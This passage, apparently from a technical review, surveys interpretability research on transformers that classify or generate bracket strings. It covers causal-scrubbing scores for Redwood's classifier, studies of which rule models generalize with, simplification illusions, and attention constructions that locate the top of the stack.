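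Each experiment used 2,000 such combinations and measured the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. The team converted this into a percentage of "loss recovered", where the original model scores 100% and a model whose outputs have been shuffled among the strings scores 0%. The shuffled loss is very high, at 4.30, because the model gives its answers high probability, which makes the loss large when they are wrong.

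| Version of the model | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Equal-count test plus depth test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The same, with the opening-bracket check | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Count path traced back to head 0.0 | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| Depth test traced to each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| The same, with the adjusted proportion | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
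| Full account of both paths | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Same prediction for every string | 0.57 | 87% | 74% |
| Outputs shuffled among strings | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The row for a constant prediction is calculated from the share of balanced strings, 26%, and is not one of the team's experiments. It gives a baseline for judging the other scores.

The first explanation recovered 88%, but its loss was much higher on balanced strings (1.31) than on unbalanced ones (0.25). This was partly because it allowed strings like `)(()` to stand in for balanced strings, since they have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, even though they make heads 1.0 and 2.0 favour "unbalanced". Adding the opening-bracket check rules out these swaps. It halved the loss on balanced strings to 0.65, reduced the loss on unbalanced strings to 0.18, and raised the overall score to 93%. This is the best evidence that the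 model checks the first bracket separately.

### Tracing the count path back to head 0.0

The 93% result concerns only what the three heads pass to the start token. A more specific experiment, which recovered 88%, also tested whether heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from head 0.0's output at position 1 and from the embedding of the first bracket.

Chan and colleagues then split head 0.0's output into two parts, the predicted vector along the single direction and the remainder. They swapped the remainders freely between strings, and the score barely changed. So the count path seems to depend on little from head 0.0 beyond that one direction. They add that this result does not make them more confident about which proportion the head computes on each string, since a wrong proportion would already have lowered the earlier score.

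In a control experiment, the team replaced head 0.0's output on this path with its output on a random string, and the model still recovered 84%. The team considered the drop from 88% significant, and it is evidence that the head matters, but most of the 88% evidently does not depend on the claim about head 0.0 being right. One likely reason is that the tests overlap. Head 2.1 can already detect every string with too many opening brackets, and the first bracket's embedding identifies strings that start with a closing one.

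### The depth test and the adjusted proportion

The depth test was harder to explain in detail. The description implies that head 2.1 only needs to know, for each position, whether the suffix starting there passes. The team therefore took the head's input at each position from a different string, requiring only that it agree with the original on the test at that position. (They also required the substitute strings to be long enough, and they treated the end token separately after discovering that its position carries information about the last bracket.)

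This version recovered only 77%, and its loss on balanced strings was 3.61. The experiment is very sensitive to small errors in the explanation, because a balanced string can need up to 40 substitute inputs and a single false alarm among them is enough to push head 2.1 toward "unbalanced". If each substitute had a 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one among 40 would be over 50%.

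One such error was the assumption that head 0.0 ignores everything before its own position. It actually gives earlier positions some weight, spread fairly evenly. Chan and colleagues replaced $p_i$ with an adjusted proportion that takes this into account:

$$p^{adj}_i = b\, p_{prefix} + (1 - b)\, p_{suffix}$$

Here $p_{prefix}$ is the share of opening brackets before position i, $p_{suffix}$ is the share from position i onward, and b is the total attention weight on the earlier positions. The team estimated b for each position and string length from the head's attention pattern. Position 1 has no earlier positions, so b is zero there and the equal-count test stays the same.

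The adjustment can change the result of the depth test at a position. Suppose b is 0.6 at the last position of an eight-bracket string. In `)))))))(`, the plain proportion at that position is 1, which clearly fails, but the adjusted proportion is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, which passes. In `((((((()`, the plain proportion is 0, which passes, but the adjusted proportion is 0.6, which fails. The team saw the first pattern in the trained model, where head 2.1 often gave no clear signal for strings that end in an opening bracket but have many more closing brackets overall. The model could still reject these strings because they fail the equal-count test.

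A model using the adjusted proportion still classifies every string correctly, because the two versions of the depth test always agree when the counts are equal. For a string of length n, the overall share $p_1$ is also a weighted average of the prefix and suffix shares, with weight (i − 1)/n on the prefix. The trained head always puts less weight than this on the prefix and more on the suffix. When the counts are equal, $p_1$ is 0.5, so the adjusted proportion is above 0.5 exactly when the suffix share is. For example, at position 4 of `())(`, a weight of 0.3 on the prefix gives 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.8, which is above 0.5, so the position still fails the depth test.

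Using the adjusted proportion raised the score from 77% to 84%, mainly by reducing the loss on balanced strings. The gain came from cases like `((((((()`, where the suffix passes but the earlier brackets leave evidence of a problem. The plain version allowed such inputs to replace those of a balanced string, and the adjusted version excludes them. When the team used the adjusted test in the simpler 93% experiment, the loss did not change significantly (from 0.30 to 0.33) because that experiment was too coarse to distinguish the two versions.

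Combining the detailed accounts of both paths, including the adjusted proportion, recovered 72%. The loss of 1.22 is roughly the sum of the losses from testing each path separately, so the two paths' errors seem to be additive.

### How much the scores mean

The full account's score of 72% is lower than that of a model that ignores the string. If such a model always gave "balanced" a probability of 26%, it would have a loss of about 0.57 and score 87%. The 88% results are only just better than this baseline, and the 93% result is clearly better. The researchers later acknowledged that they should have included this comparison.

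They also defended the full account. The patched-together model keeps the original's extreme confidence, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss. They expected that just rescaling its outputs would bring the loss well below that of a constant prediction. The accuracy figures give this some support, since the full account gets 82% of strings right and always answering "unbalanced" would get 74%. But that margin is modest, given that the original model is almost never wrong.

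Another difficulty is that many properties of random strings correlate with being unbalanced, so a slightly wrong explanation can score well. Chan and colleagues note that the 88% result in their first experiment would not, on its own, have revealed that the opening-bracket check was missing. They noticed the omission because they had already studied the heads by other means. They expect that their remaining claims also miss details of what the model computes.

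Some scores even rose for reasons the team considered unjustified. In one variant of the 77% experiment, they split head 2.1's input at each position into several parts and took each part from a different string. The explanation tested by this variant is more specific and permits more swaps, so it should not have scored higher, yet it recovered 84%. Mixing parts from several strings had apparently diluted the false alarms that spoiled the original experiment. The team proposes letting an adversary require the parts to come from the same string whenever the explanation allows it, which would bring the score back to 77%.

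An average can also look good because swaps help on some strings and hurt on others. This probably matters little here, since a model with a loss of 0.0003 has almost no room to improve. A more basic limit is that scrubbing only checks which strings are interchangeable at a given point, so it can't distinguish the model's procedure from another that always gives the same result there.

### Later work on the same circuit

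ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, turned the bracket classifier into a course exercise. *Understanding models trained on small tasks*, a 2026 online companion from arena-in-12-weeks, describes a model with the same layout of three layers and two heads per layer. The model's vectors have 56 coordinates, and each feed-forward part has 56 hidden units.

arena-in-12-weeks describes largely the same circuit as the Redwood study. Head 0.0 attends roughly uniformly to the suffix and writes opening and closing brackets in opposite directions. The feed-forward layers separate zero from nonzero totals, and head 2.0 copies the result from position 1 to the start token. Across 3,604 strings, head 2.0 contributed most to rejecting strings with unequal counts, and head 2.1 to rejecting those that failed the right-to-left depth test. As in the Redwood study, the roles overlapped. arena-in-12-weeks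 also describes the evidence as stronger for the count path than for the depth path. It suggests activation patching on head 0.0 as a further check but reports no result.

This exercise can't be counted as an independent replication, because it uses a saved model supplied by ARENA that may be Redwood's own. The matching head numbers are weak evidence that it is. The two heads in a layer are interchangeable before training, so a separately trained model with the same circuit would have the same head numbers in both the first and third layers only about one time in four. If it is the same model, the exercise shows that others can repeat the measurements, but not that a new training run would produce the same circuit.

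In *Exploring Attention Patterns and Neural Activations in Transformer Architectures for Sequence Classification*, Molinolo De Ferrari (2024) trained new classifiers on Dyck-1 and Dyck-3. Models without a causal mask reached perfect accuracy, while causal masking made training and generalization harder. The attention patterns lined up with the dependencies between brackets. These results show that the success of Redwood's model was not a fluke of one training run. They don't establish whether the new models used the same method, because an attention pattern shows only where a head reads from, and Redwood's explanation also depends on what head 0.0 writes and how later layers use it.

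The detailed evidence for this circuit comes from one trained model, or possibly two. Other bracket classifiers learn only one of the two tests, so even a complete account of this model would not show what training usually produces.

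## Which rule a bracket model follows on unfamiliar strings

Redwood's classifier needed the depth test as well as the count test because some of its training strings pass one and fail the other. About 12% of random 40-bracket strings have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but don't nest properly. Li and colleagues left all such strings out of their training data, so a model could get a perfect training score either by comparing the two totals or by checking the nesting. The training score therefore doesn't reveal which of these rules a model learned, but the model's answer on `)(` does, because a model that compares totals accepts the string and one that checks the nesting rejects it.

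The researchers trained 270 transformers on data that left out one kind of string, then tried to predict how each model would treat that kind from its attention patterns on familiar strings.

### Two rules that fit the same training data

The equal-count rule requires only that the two totals match, while the nested rule accepts exactly the strings in Dyck-1.

| Example | Equal-count rule | Nested rule | Used for |
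|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | accept | accept | training |
| `(()(` | reject | reject | training |
| `())(` | accept | reject | final test only |

The training set had 200,000 distinct strings of 2 to 40 brackets, half of the first kind and half of the second, and each model trained on the full set five times. The final test used only the third kind. Li and colleagues scored "reject" as the correct answer, so a model that follows the equal-count rule gets 0% and one that follows the nested rule gets 100%. This scoring is a convention, because nothing in the training data favours the nested rule.

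The 270 models were split evenly between one, two and three layers. They also differed in number of heads, initial weights, order of the training data, and weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. All reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the two familiar kinds.

The models disagreed widely on the third kind of string. Sixty-six accepted every string, and 61 of those had a single layer. Only 28 scored 90% or more, all with two or three layers, and just three rejected every string. So most models that tended towards the nested rule followed it only approximately. None of the one-layer models learned it. This fits the averaging construction, which needs a second layer to carry evidence of an early error to the end of the string.

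Chance also had a large effect. Changing only the initial weights, or only the order of the training data, could move a model's score on the unfamiliar strings by more than 90 percentage points.

Some models followed an unexpected third rule. Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 accepted an unfamiliar string exactly when it began with an opening bracket. This rule gives a score of about 55%, the share of unfamiliar strings that begin with a closing bracket. Among all strings with ten brackets of each kind, half begin with a closing bracket and one in eleven nests properly. The nested strings all begin with an opening bracket, so removing them raises the share that begin with a closing bracket from 50% to 55%.

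These 18 models cannot have relied on the first bracket alone for familiar strings, or they would have accepted about half of the unbalanced ones. They must have used another method, which lost its influence when the strings changed. So the rule a model follows on unfamiliar strings need not explain its success on familiar ones.

### Reading the rule from attention patterns

Li and colleagues looked at where each head attends from the end token, which can see the whole string. They divided the brackets into violations, where the depth is below zero, and the rest. They then looked for two kinds of head.

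A violation-detecting head attends mostly to violations, the brackets where the depth is below zero. A sign-matching head attends mostly to brackets whose depth is on the same side of zero as the last one's. In `())(((`, the depths are 1, 0, −1, 0, 1 and 2. A violation-detecting head attends mostly to position 3, while a sign-matching head attends mostly to the other five positions because the last depth is 2. In `())))(`, which ends at depth −2, both kinds of head attend mostly to positions 3 to 6. A head counted as one of these kinds only if it showed the pattern on at least 80% of the strings that contained both violations and other brackets. The researchers called both kinds hierarchical heads and found none in the first layer of any model.

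A hierarchical head on familiar strings was a good sign that a model would reject the unfamiliar ones. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings. Lacking one was less informative, because only 68% of the models that rejected more than half had one. The other 32% may have used nearly uniform attention, which can also support the nested rule.

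A stricter test fitted a predictor on some models and evaluated it on the rest. The table below gives the AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen model that follows the nested rule higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Information used | New models, familiar training settings | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
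| Summary statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Number of layers, heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the predictor had been trained on models with the same settings, the settings alone predicted a model's rule better than anything measured inside the network. This is partly because some settings nearly determine the rule. For example, every one-layer model with weight decay learned the equal-count rule. Attention patterns were more useful for a combination of depth and weight decay that was missing from the predictor's training data, where the settings had almost no predictive value. Even there, a score of 0.73 means the predictor ranked many models in the wrong order.

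### What happened when the researchers removed the patterns

If hierarchical heads implement the nested rule, removing their attention patterns should make models accept more of the unfamiliar strings. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head in a model to attend uniformly while leaving everything else unchanged.

Models with violation-detecting heads did get worse at rejecting these strings. Models with sign-matching heads got better, even though the two kinds of head predicted the nested rule about equally well. Changing one head at a time, or replacing each head's attention with its average pattern, had weaker effects in the same directions. Sign-matching heads therefore indicate that a model follows the nested rule, but they make it follow the rule less well.

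Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are either side effects of learning the nested rule or useful parts that malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They doubt that the heads are left over from early training, because weight decay tends to remove unneeded parts, yet sign-matching heads were more common in models trained with it.

The reversal appeared only when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as in the prediction test, removing either kind tended to make models worse at rejecting unfamiliar strings. One reason is that a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on unfamiliar ones. The patterns that predict a model's rule in advance may therefore often help carry out that rule.

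In a second experiment, an attention pattern helped predict which rule a model would follow but had no measurable causal role. Li and colleagues analysed 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front starts the question with "doesn't", while one that moves the main clause's auxiliary starts with "does". The training sentences fit both rules. Models with an early head that attended to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences were more likely to choose it in unfamiliar ones, but removing that attention pattern changed the average result by less than one percentage point. The researchers therefore present the reversal on brackets as proof that such reversals can occur, not as a general pattern.

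### Predicting behaviour and describing a mechanism

Predicting what a model will output for new strings is different from describing which parts of the model produce that output, and how. A feature of the model can help with the prediction without being part of the mechanism, much as a barometer can forecast a storm without contributing to it. In an earlier workshop paper, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) used a bracket task to challenge the view that only causal intervention can explain what a model does. They consider an attention pattern useful if it reveals the model's rule, whether or not it implements that rule.

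In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue for causal evidence and separate three kinds of claim, each needing stronger evidence than the last. For brackets, the weakest claim is an association, such as that models with hierarchical heads tend to reject strings like `)(`. A stronger claim, which needs an intervention to support it, is that flattening the attention changes how many such strings a model rejects under the conditions tested. The strongest claim is counterfactual, that a particular model would have accepted a particular string if a particular head had attended differently. Making this claim requires deciding what else stays fixed.

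By this standard, Li and colleagues have the right evidence for their main claim, which is that there is an association. They tested it on models they hadn't used to fit the predictor. The evidence would be insufficient only if they also claimed that the heads carry out the nested rule.

Joshi and colleagues raise a further objection that is harder to answer. They argue that a method's success in practice may not carry over to new conditions, and that nobody can tell when a method will stop working without knowing why it works. The fall from 0.85 to 0.73 with new training settings is a mild example. The correlation alone does not show how much further the score would fall with a different architecture or task.

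There is also evidence that causally relevant features predict better. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. In one task, the model had to decide whether a price lay between two bounds. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.96 on familiar prompts, but only 0.63 when the currency format changed.

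Their own method first finds the activations that carry the intermediate steps of the comparison. It then copies them from the new prompt into runs on other prompts and checks whether the answers change as they should. Its score fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. It was the best predictor in eight of the ten such changes to five tasks.

Choosing causally relevant activations alone was not enough. An ordinary probe on the same activations dropped from 0.96 to 0.69 when the currency format changed. Huang and colleagues also found early-layer activations that strongly affected the output but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is correct.

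Huang and colleagues predict whether one model will get a particular question right, while Li and colleagues predict which rule each of many models follows. A side effect of learning the nested rule can be as informative for Li and colleagues' prediction as the parts of the model that implement the rule. Structure inside the network can also help compare models. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, ranked 48 image classifiers by how well they handle unfamiliar image styles, and comparing the models' circuits worked better than comparing their activations.

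None of this guarantees useful predictions about large language models in ordinary use. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents tools for reading a model's activations and asked them to predict how edits to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. These agents did no better than agents that could only read the transcript.

### When a simplified model stops matching the original

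*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) found a related problem in transformers trained on Dyck languages. The paper tested whether a simplified copy of a model still behaves like the original on unfamiliar data. Researchers often simplify a network before they interpret it, for example with singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, so a researcher can keep those few and discard the rest.

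The study repeatedly found cases where the simplified models matched the originals more closely on data like the training set than on tests of systematic generalization. These tests use new combinations, such as unfamiliar bracket structures or deeper nesting. Sometimes the original handled the new data and the simplified model failed. In other cases the simplified model did better, which also makes it a misleading description of the original.

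For example, suppose a model trained on depths up to 10 represents depth d with two coordinates, min(d, 10) and max(0, d − 10). The second coordinate is zero for every training string, so SVD on those strings discards it. The simplified model agrees with the original at every depth up to 10. The original represents depth 12 as (10, 2), but the simplified model represents it as (10, 0), the same as depth 10.

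The simplified model could also succeed where the original fails. If the second coordinate only caused errors at greater depths, discarding it would remove those errors. A researcher who studied only the simplified model would then wrongly expect the original to work at those depths.

### Testing an explanation where its rivals disagree

In the first study, models that agree on familiar strings follow different rules on unfamiliar ones. In the second, a model and its simplified version can also agree on familiar strings but diverge on unfamiliar ones. Testing an explanation of a model only on strings like its training data therefore can't show whether the explanation holds for other strings, however many familiar ones researchers check.

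Causal experiments have the same limitation if they use only familiar strings. When Li and colleagues made all attention uniform, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 percentage points on average, but the effect on unfamiliar strings was often large. Someone who tested only familiar strings could conclude that the attention patterns hardly matter. Li and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network can compensate on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. Comparing the totals would be enough, since it needs only uniform attention and gives the right answer for every familiar string.

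A better test uses strings on which the competing explanations predict different answers. The shortest string that distinguishes the equal-count rule from the nested rule is `)(`. If a simplified model may have lost information about depth, the test needs strings nested more deeply than those used to simplify it. The causal scrubbing of Redwood's classifier included random strings on which the count test and the depth test give different answers.

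Passing one such test doesn't show that a model follows the same rule on all strings. The unfamiliar strings used by Li and colleagues had at most 40 brackets, as did the training strings, so even the three models that rejected all the unfamiliar strings might follow a different rule on strings of 100 brackets.

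## How attention can find the matching bracket

The classifiers in the previous two sections read only one type of bracket, so they could work with totals and nesting depth. With several types, a model also has to find the most recent unclosed bracket, the top of the stack, because it determines which closing bracket may come next. Yao and colleagues proved in two ways that attention can do this for bounded Dyck languages. One construction is a two-layer network that predicts the next symbol by computing the depth at every position and then using depth to locate the top of the stack. The other is a classifier with D + 1 layers that removes matched pairs from the inside out, without computing depth.

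### Why depth is enough to locate a bracket

The two-layer network relies on the fact that the top of the stack is always the latest opening bracket whose depth equals the current depth, where an opening bracket's depth includes the bracket itself. In `(()[()`, the depths are 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and 2, so the current depth is 2. The second `(` and the `[` are the opening brackets with that depth. The `[` came later, so it is the top of the stack, and if the next symbol is a closing bracket, it must be `]`.

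To see why this always works, suppose the current depth is 2 and take the latest opening bracket at depth 2. If a later symbol had closed it, the depth would have fallen to 1. Returning to 2 would have taken a later opening bracket at depth 2, and there is none, so the bracket is still open. No deeper bracket can be open, because the depth would then be more than 2.

### Turning depth into an angle

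The first layer measures depth by averaging, as in the construction for Dyck-1, and ignores bracket types. The start token contributes +1, so it acts like an unclosed opening bracket at the bottom of the stack. Let $h_i$ be the stack height at position $i$, including the start token, so it equals the nesting depth plus one. If the start token is at position 1, a uniform head outputs $h_i/i$.

The second layer cannot use this number directly, partly because it depends on the position. Even the height would not work, because attention compares vectors by their dot product, and the product of two numbers is not largest when they are equal. A query with height 2 would score 2, 4 and 6 against heights 1, 2 and 3, so the greatest height would always score highest.

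Yao and colleagues solve both problems by converting the height into an angle. A second average, to which only the start token contributes, supplies 1/i. The feed-forward layer combines the two averages into a pair of numbers, and layer normalization removes their common factor of 1/i:

$$\left(\frac{D+2-h_i}{i},\; \frac{h_i}{i}\right) \;\to\; u_i = (\cos\theta_i,\, \sin\theta_i), \qquad \theta_i = \arctan\frac{h_i}{D+2-h_i}$$

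Layer normalization also subtracts the mean, which would distort the pair. To prevent this, the network includes each number's negative, which makes the mean zero, and discards the negatives afterwards.

Each height now has its own direction. The dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so it equals 1 when the heights are the same and is below 1 − 1/(10D²) when they differ.

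### The score that selects the top of the stack

In the second layer, the attention score from position i to an earlier position j, or to i itself, is

$$s_{ij} = 20D^2\,(u_i \cdot u_j) + \frac{j}{n} + 2\,o_j$$

where $o_j$ is 1 for an opening bracket or the start token and 0 for a closing bracket, and n is the maximum length. The constants give depth priority over position. An opening bracket at the right height scores more than 20D² + 2. A closing bracket at the right height scores at most 20D² + 1, because it lacks the bonus of 2 for opening brackets. At any other height, the first term falls by more than 2, since 20D² × 1/(10D²) = 2, so even an opening bracket scores less than 20D² + 1. Only opening brackets at the right height can win, and among these the term j/n favours the latest.

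Here is the calculation for the prefix `(()[()` with D = 3. The complete string could be `(()[()])`, which has length n = 10 including its start and end tokens. The last column gives the scores when the query is the `)` at position 7.

| Position | Token | Height | Angle | Score from position 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | 1 | 14.0° | 135.3 |
| 2 | `(` | 2 | 33.7° | 168.4 |
| 3 | `(` | 3 | 56.3° | 182.3 |
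| 4 | `)` | 2 | 33.7° | 166.6 |
| 5 | `[` | 3 | 56.3° | 182.5 |
| 6 | `(` | 4 | 76.0° | 172.1 |
| 7 | `)` | 3 | 56.3° | 180.7 |

Position 5 gets the highest attention score, and the head copies its bracket type. The feed-forward layer then allows `]`, and it also allows any opening bracket because the nesting depth of 2 is below the limit. After the `]` at position 8, the height is 2 and the `(` at position 2 scores highest. After the final `)`, the height is 1 and the start token scores highest, which means the stack is empty and the string may end.

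Yao and colleagues call this a soft-attention network, but its second layer needs attention that is almost hard. Ordinary softmax on the scores in the table would put only 50% of the weight on position 5, with 41% on position 3 and 8% on position 7. Multiplying all the scores by 50 raises the weight on position 5 to more than 99.99%. Longer strings need a larger factor, because the scores of two candidates can differ by as little as 2/n, or 0.002 in a string of 1,000 tokens. So the parameters of a softmax version have to depend on the maximum string length.

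The same design can generate Dyck-k with no depth limit if n replaces D in the formula for the angle. The angles for neighbouring heights can then be so close that the position term would outweigh the difference between them, so Yao and colleagues shrink that term to j/n³. They note that training may not find this version.

### Removing matched pairs layer by layer

The classifier with D + 1 layers gives each bracket a match bit and an error bit, both initially 0. In each of the first D layers, a left head uses hard attention to find the nearest unmatched bracket before each position, and a right head does the same for the nearest one after it. If $m_j$ is the match bit at position j, the left head's score is $j/n - m_j$ and the right head's is $1 - j/n - m_j$. Subtracting the match bit makes every matched bracket score lower than every unmatched one, and the position term gives the nearest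 unmatched bracket the highest score.

The feed-forward layer compares each opening bracket with the bracket found on its right, and each closing bracket with the one found on its left. If the pair is an opening and a closing bracket of the same type, the layer sets the match bit to 1. If their types differ, it sets the error bit to 1. If both are opening or both are closing brackets, it changes nothing.

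The string `(())(()())` has depth 2, so two such layers are enough.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | `(` | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` | `(` | `)` | `(` | `)` | `)` |
| Match bit after layer 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Match bit after layer 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first layer matches the three adjacent pairs, at positions 2–3, 6–7 and 8–9, which leaves `()()`. In the second layer, the left head at position 10 gives position 9 a score of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and position 5 a score of 0.5, so it skips the two inner pairs and finds the correct partner at position 5. The same layer also matches positions 1 and 4.

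Yang and colleagues work through this string in their recipe for Dyck-(1, 2) and get the same pairs. Their "active bit" is the reverse of the match bit, starting at 1 and dropping to 0 when a bracket is matched. Their printed formula for the second layer's scores seems to have a sign error, since it would give higher scores to brackets that are already matched. The scores of Yao and colleagues have the correct sign.

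With several bracket types, the update also has to skip brackets that are already matched. In `[()]`, the first layer matches the inner pair. In the second layer, the right head at the inner `(` finds `]`, the only unmatched bracket after it, which is of a different type. Yao and colleagues describe "matched" as a separate state, but their printed formula for the error bit does not check for it. Taken literally, the formula would produce an error here, and the transformer would reject a valid string. Applying the update only to unmatched brackets fixes this.

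The last layer checks for faults. It gives each position a score of $e_j + 1 - m_j$, where $e_j$ is the error bit and $m_j$ is the match bit, and copies both bits from the position with the highest score. If every bracket has a partner and there are no errors, all the scores are 0 and the head copies an error bit of 0 and a match bit of 1. Otherwise a faulty bracket has the highest score. Hard attention copies that bracket's bits unchanged however long the string is, whereas averaging over all positions would weaken the signal from a single fault as the string grew.

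The number of layers determines the maximum nesting depth the classifier accepts. Each layer removes the innermost remaining pairs, so `((()))` still has an unmatched outer pair after two layers, and a classifier built for D = 2 rejects it.

This method does not work with a causal mask. An opening bracket's match bit can change only once its closing bracket is visible, and that bracket always comes later. The two-layer network avoids this problem because it uses the current depth to work out which brackets are still open, instead of marking opening brackets as closed.

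### Replacing positional encodings with a start token

Both constructions use the encoding i/n, which requires choosing a maximum length in advance. In *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*, Hayakawa and Sato remove the encoding and instead derive positions from the start token and the causal mask.

Their first layer gives the start token a fixed attention score a and every other token a score of 0. After i brackets, the start token has a weight of $e^a/(e^a+i)$, and the brackets share the remaining $i/(e^a+i)$. Normalization turns these two numbers into the cosine and sine of an angle:

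$$\phi(i) = \arctan\frac{i}{e^a}$$

The angle grows with every bracket, so it can serve as a positional encoding. With a = 0, it is 45° at position 1, 63° at position 2 and 72° at position 3. The second layer applies the same method to the sum of +1s and −1s, which gives an angle of $\arctan(d/e^a)$ for nesting depth d. A third layer finds the type of the next closing bracket by attending to the latest position with the right depth. These three layers are enough to generate Dyck-k without a depth limit.

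The classifier has five layers. A closing bracket's depth is one lower than its partner's, so the third layer computes depth plus one. In the fourth layer, each closing bracket attends to the latest opening bracket at this higher depth, and the feed-forward part compares their types. The fifth layer checks for mismatches anywhere in the string and tests whether the final depth is zero. In `([)]`, for example, the `)` has depth 1, so it attends to the latest opening bracket at depth 2, which is `[`. The types don't match, so the classifier rejects the string.

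After a mismatch, depth no longer reliably identifies a bracket's partner, so comparisons at later positions may be wrong. These errors don't change the result, because the first mismatch is enough to reject the string.

Large depths are hard to tell apart, like the large totals recovered from a start token earlier. With a = 0, the angles for depths 10 and 11 differ by only 0.5°. Yao and colleagues' formula spreads a limited number of heights over the available range, so with D = 10, heights 10 and 11 are 6.1° apart. Hayakawa and Sato's network can handle any depth in principle, but the weights that sharpen its scores must grow with the length of the longest string. They assume numbers of unlimited precision and acknowledge that it is unclear whether the network would work in the 16-bit or smaller number formats that real models often use.

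Their network also normalizes inside the feed-forward part, after its first matrix multiplication, which is unusual. To see whether this harms ordinary language modelling, they trained four models with 124 million weights each. On Wikipedia text, their arrangement reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 19.17, against 19.11 and 19.44 for the two usual arrangements. On a second collection of web text, it did slightly worse than both. The arrangement is therefore workable in small language models, but nobody has shown whether the proofs depend on it.

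### What each construction requires

| Construction | Language | Layers | Source of positions | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor using depth | Dyck-(k, D) | 2 | i/n | Uniform, then nearly hard |
| Classifier removing pairs | Dyck-(k, D) | D + 1 | i/n | Hard, in both directions |
| Predictor without encodings | Dyck-k | 3 | Start token | Two averages, then nearly hard |
| Classifier without encodings | Dyck-k | 5 | Start token | Averages for position and depth, then nearly hard |

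The predictors and classifiers solve different tasks, so their layer counts cannot be compared directly. Yao and colleagues also adapt each design to the other task. The depth method needs three layers as a classifier, and the pair-removal method needs D layers as a predictor, so the depth method needs far fewer layers when nesting is deep.

All four constructions need about log k coordinates per token in each layer, because they encode the bracket type in binary. For 128 types, seven coordinates are enough. The pair-removal classifier needs more memory in total, since its number of layers grows with D.

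A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward. For k bracket types nested up to D deep, that memory must be proportional to D log k because it has to hold the whole stack. With 128 types and a depth of 15, this takes 105 bits. A transformer can leave each opening bracket at its own position and retrieve it when it becomes the top of the stack. But the transformer's running time grows with the square of the string's length, and its numerical precision must grow with the logarithm of the length. Yao and colleagues prove that hard attention can't avoid this precision requirement.

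The saving depends on only one closing bracket being legal at a time. In Shuffle-Dyck-k, any combination of the k closing brackets may be legal, so there are 2ᵏ possible sets. Hayakawa and Sato prove that the width of a network generating this language must grow at least about as fast as k/log k.

### Attention to the top of the stack in trained models

In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) had already reported this kind of attention in trained models. They trained causal transformers with two layers and four heads per layer to predict the legal next symbols in 32,000 strings of up to 50 brackets. When the input had a start token, the second layer put nearly all its attention on the last unmatched opening bracket, or on the start token if every bracket was closed.

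In `([])`, for example, the `]` attended to `(` rather than to its partner `[`. The depth-based predictor does the same, because it has to find the bracket that is still open after `]` closes `[`. Opening brackets attended to themselves, which also agrees with the construction, since a bracket that has just opened is the top of the stack. In the example that Ebrahimi and colleagues show in full, only one of the four heads follows this pattern.

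A model counted as "compatible" with this pattern on a string if, at every closing bracket that left other brackets open, at least one head gave its highest weight to the top of the stack. Models with a start token were compatible on all strings of the training lengths and on most longer ones. Across lengths from 50 to 100, compatibility and accuracy correlated at about 0.9 or higher. This is only modest evidence that the models rely on the pattern, because both could decline with length for separate reasons.

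The models without a start token were almost perfectly accurate on Dyck-2 strings of 40 to 50 brackets, yet their compatibility was close to zero. So a model can predict correctly at lengths like those in its training data without any head that picks out the top of the stack in this way. Later work found many other attention patterns in accurate models.

The start token made a large difference on longer strings. The table shows the percentage of strings on which the model predicted the correct set of next symbols at every position.

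| Bracket types | With start token, 76–100 brackets | With start token, 102–126 | Without, 76–100 | Without, 102–126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.9 |
| 2 | 93.3 | 58.8 | 14.5 | near 0 |
| 3 | 93.2 | 66.9 | 32.6 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 93.8 | 72.4 | 42.9 | 9.1 |

The start token hardly matters with one bracket type, as expected from the averaging construction, which needs only the sign of the depth. A model must compare depths with each other when there are two or more types, and the start token makes this possible by providing a fixed reference.

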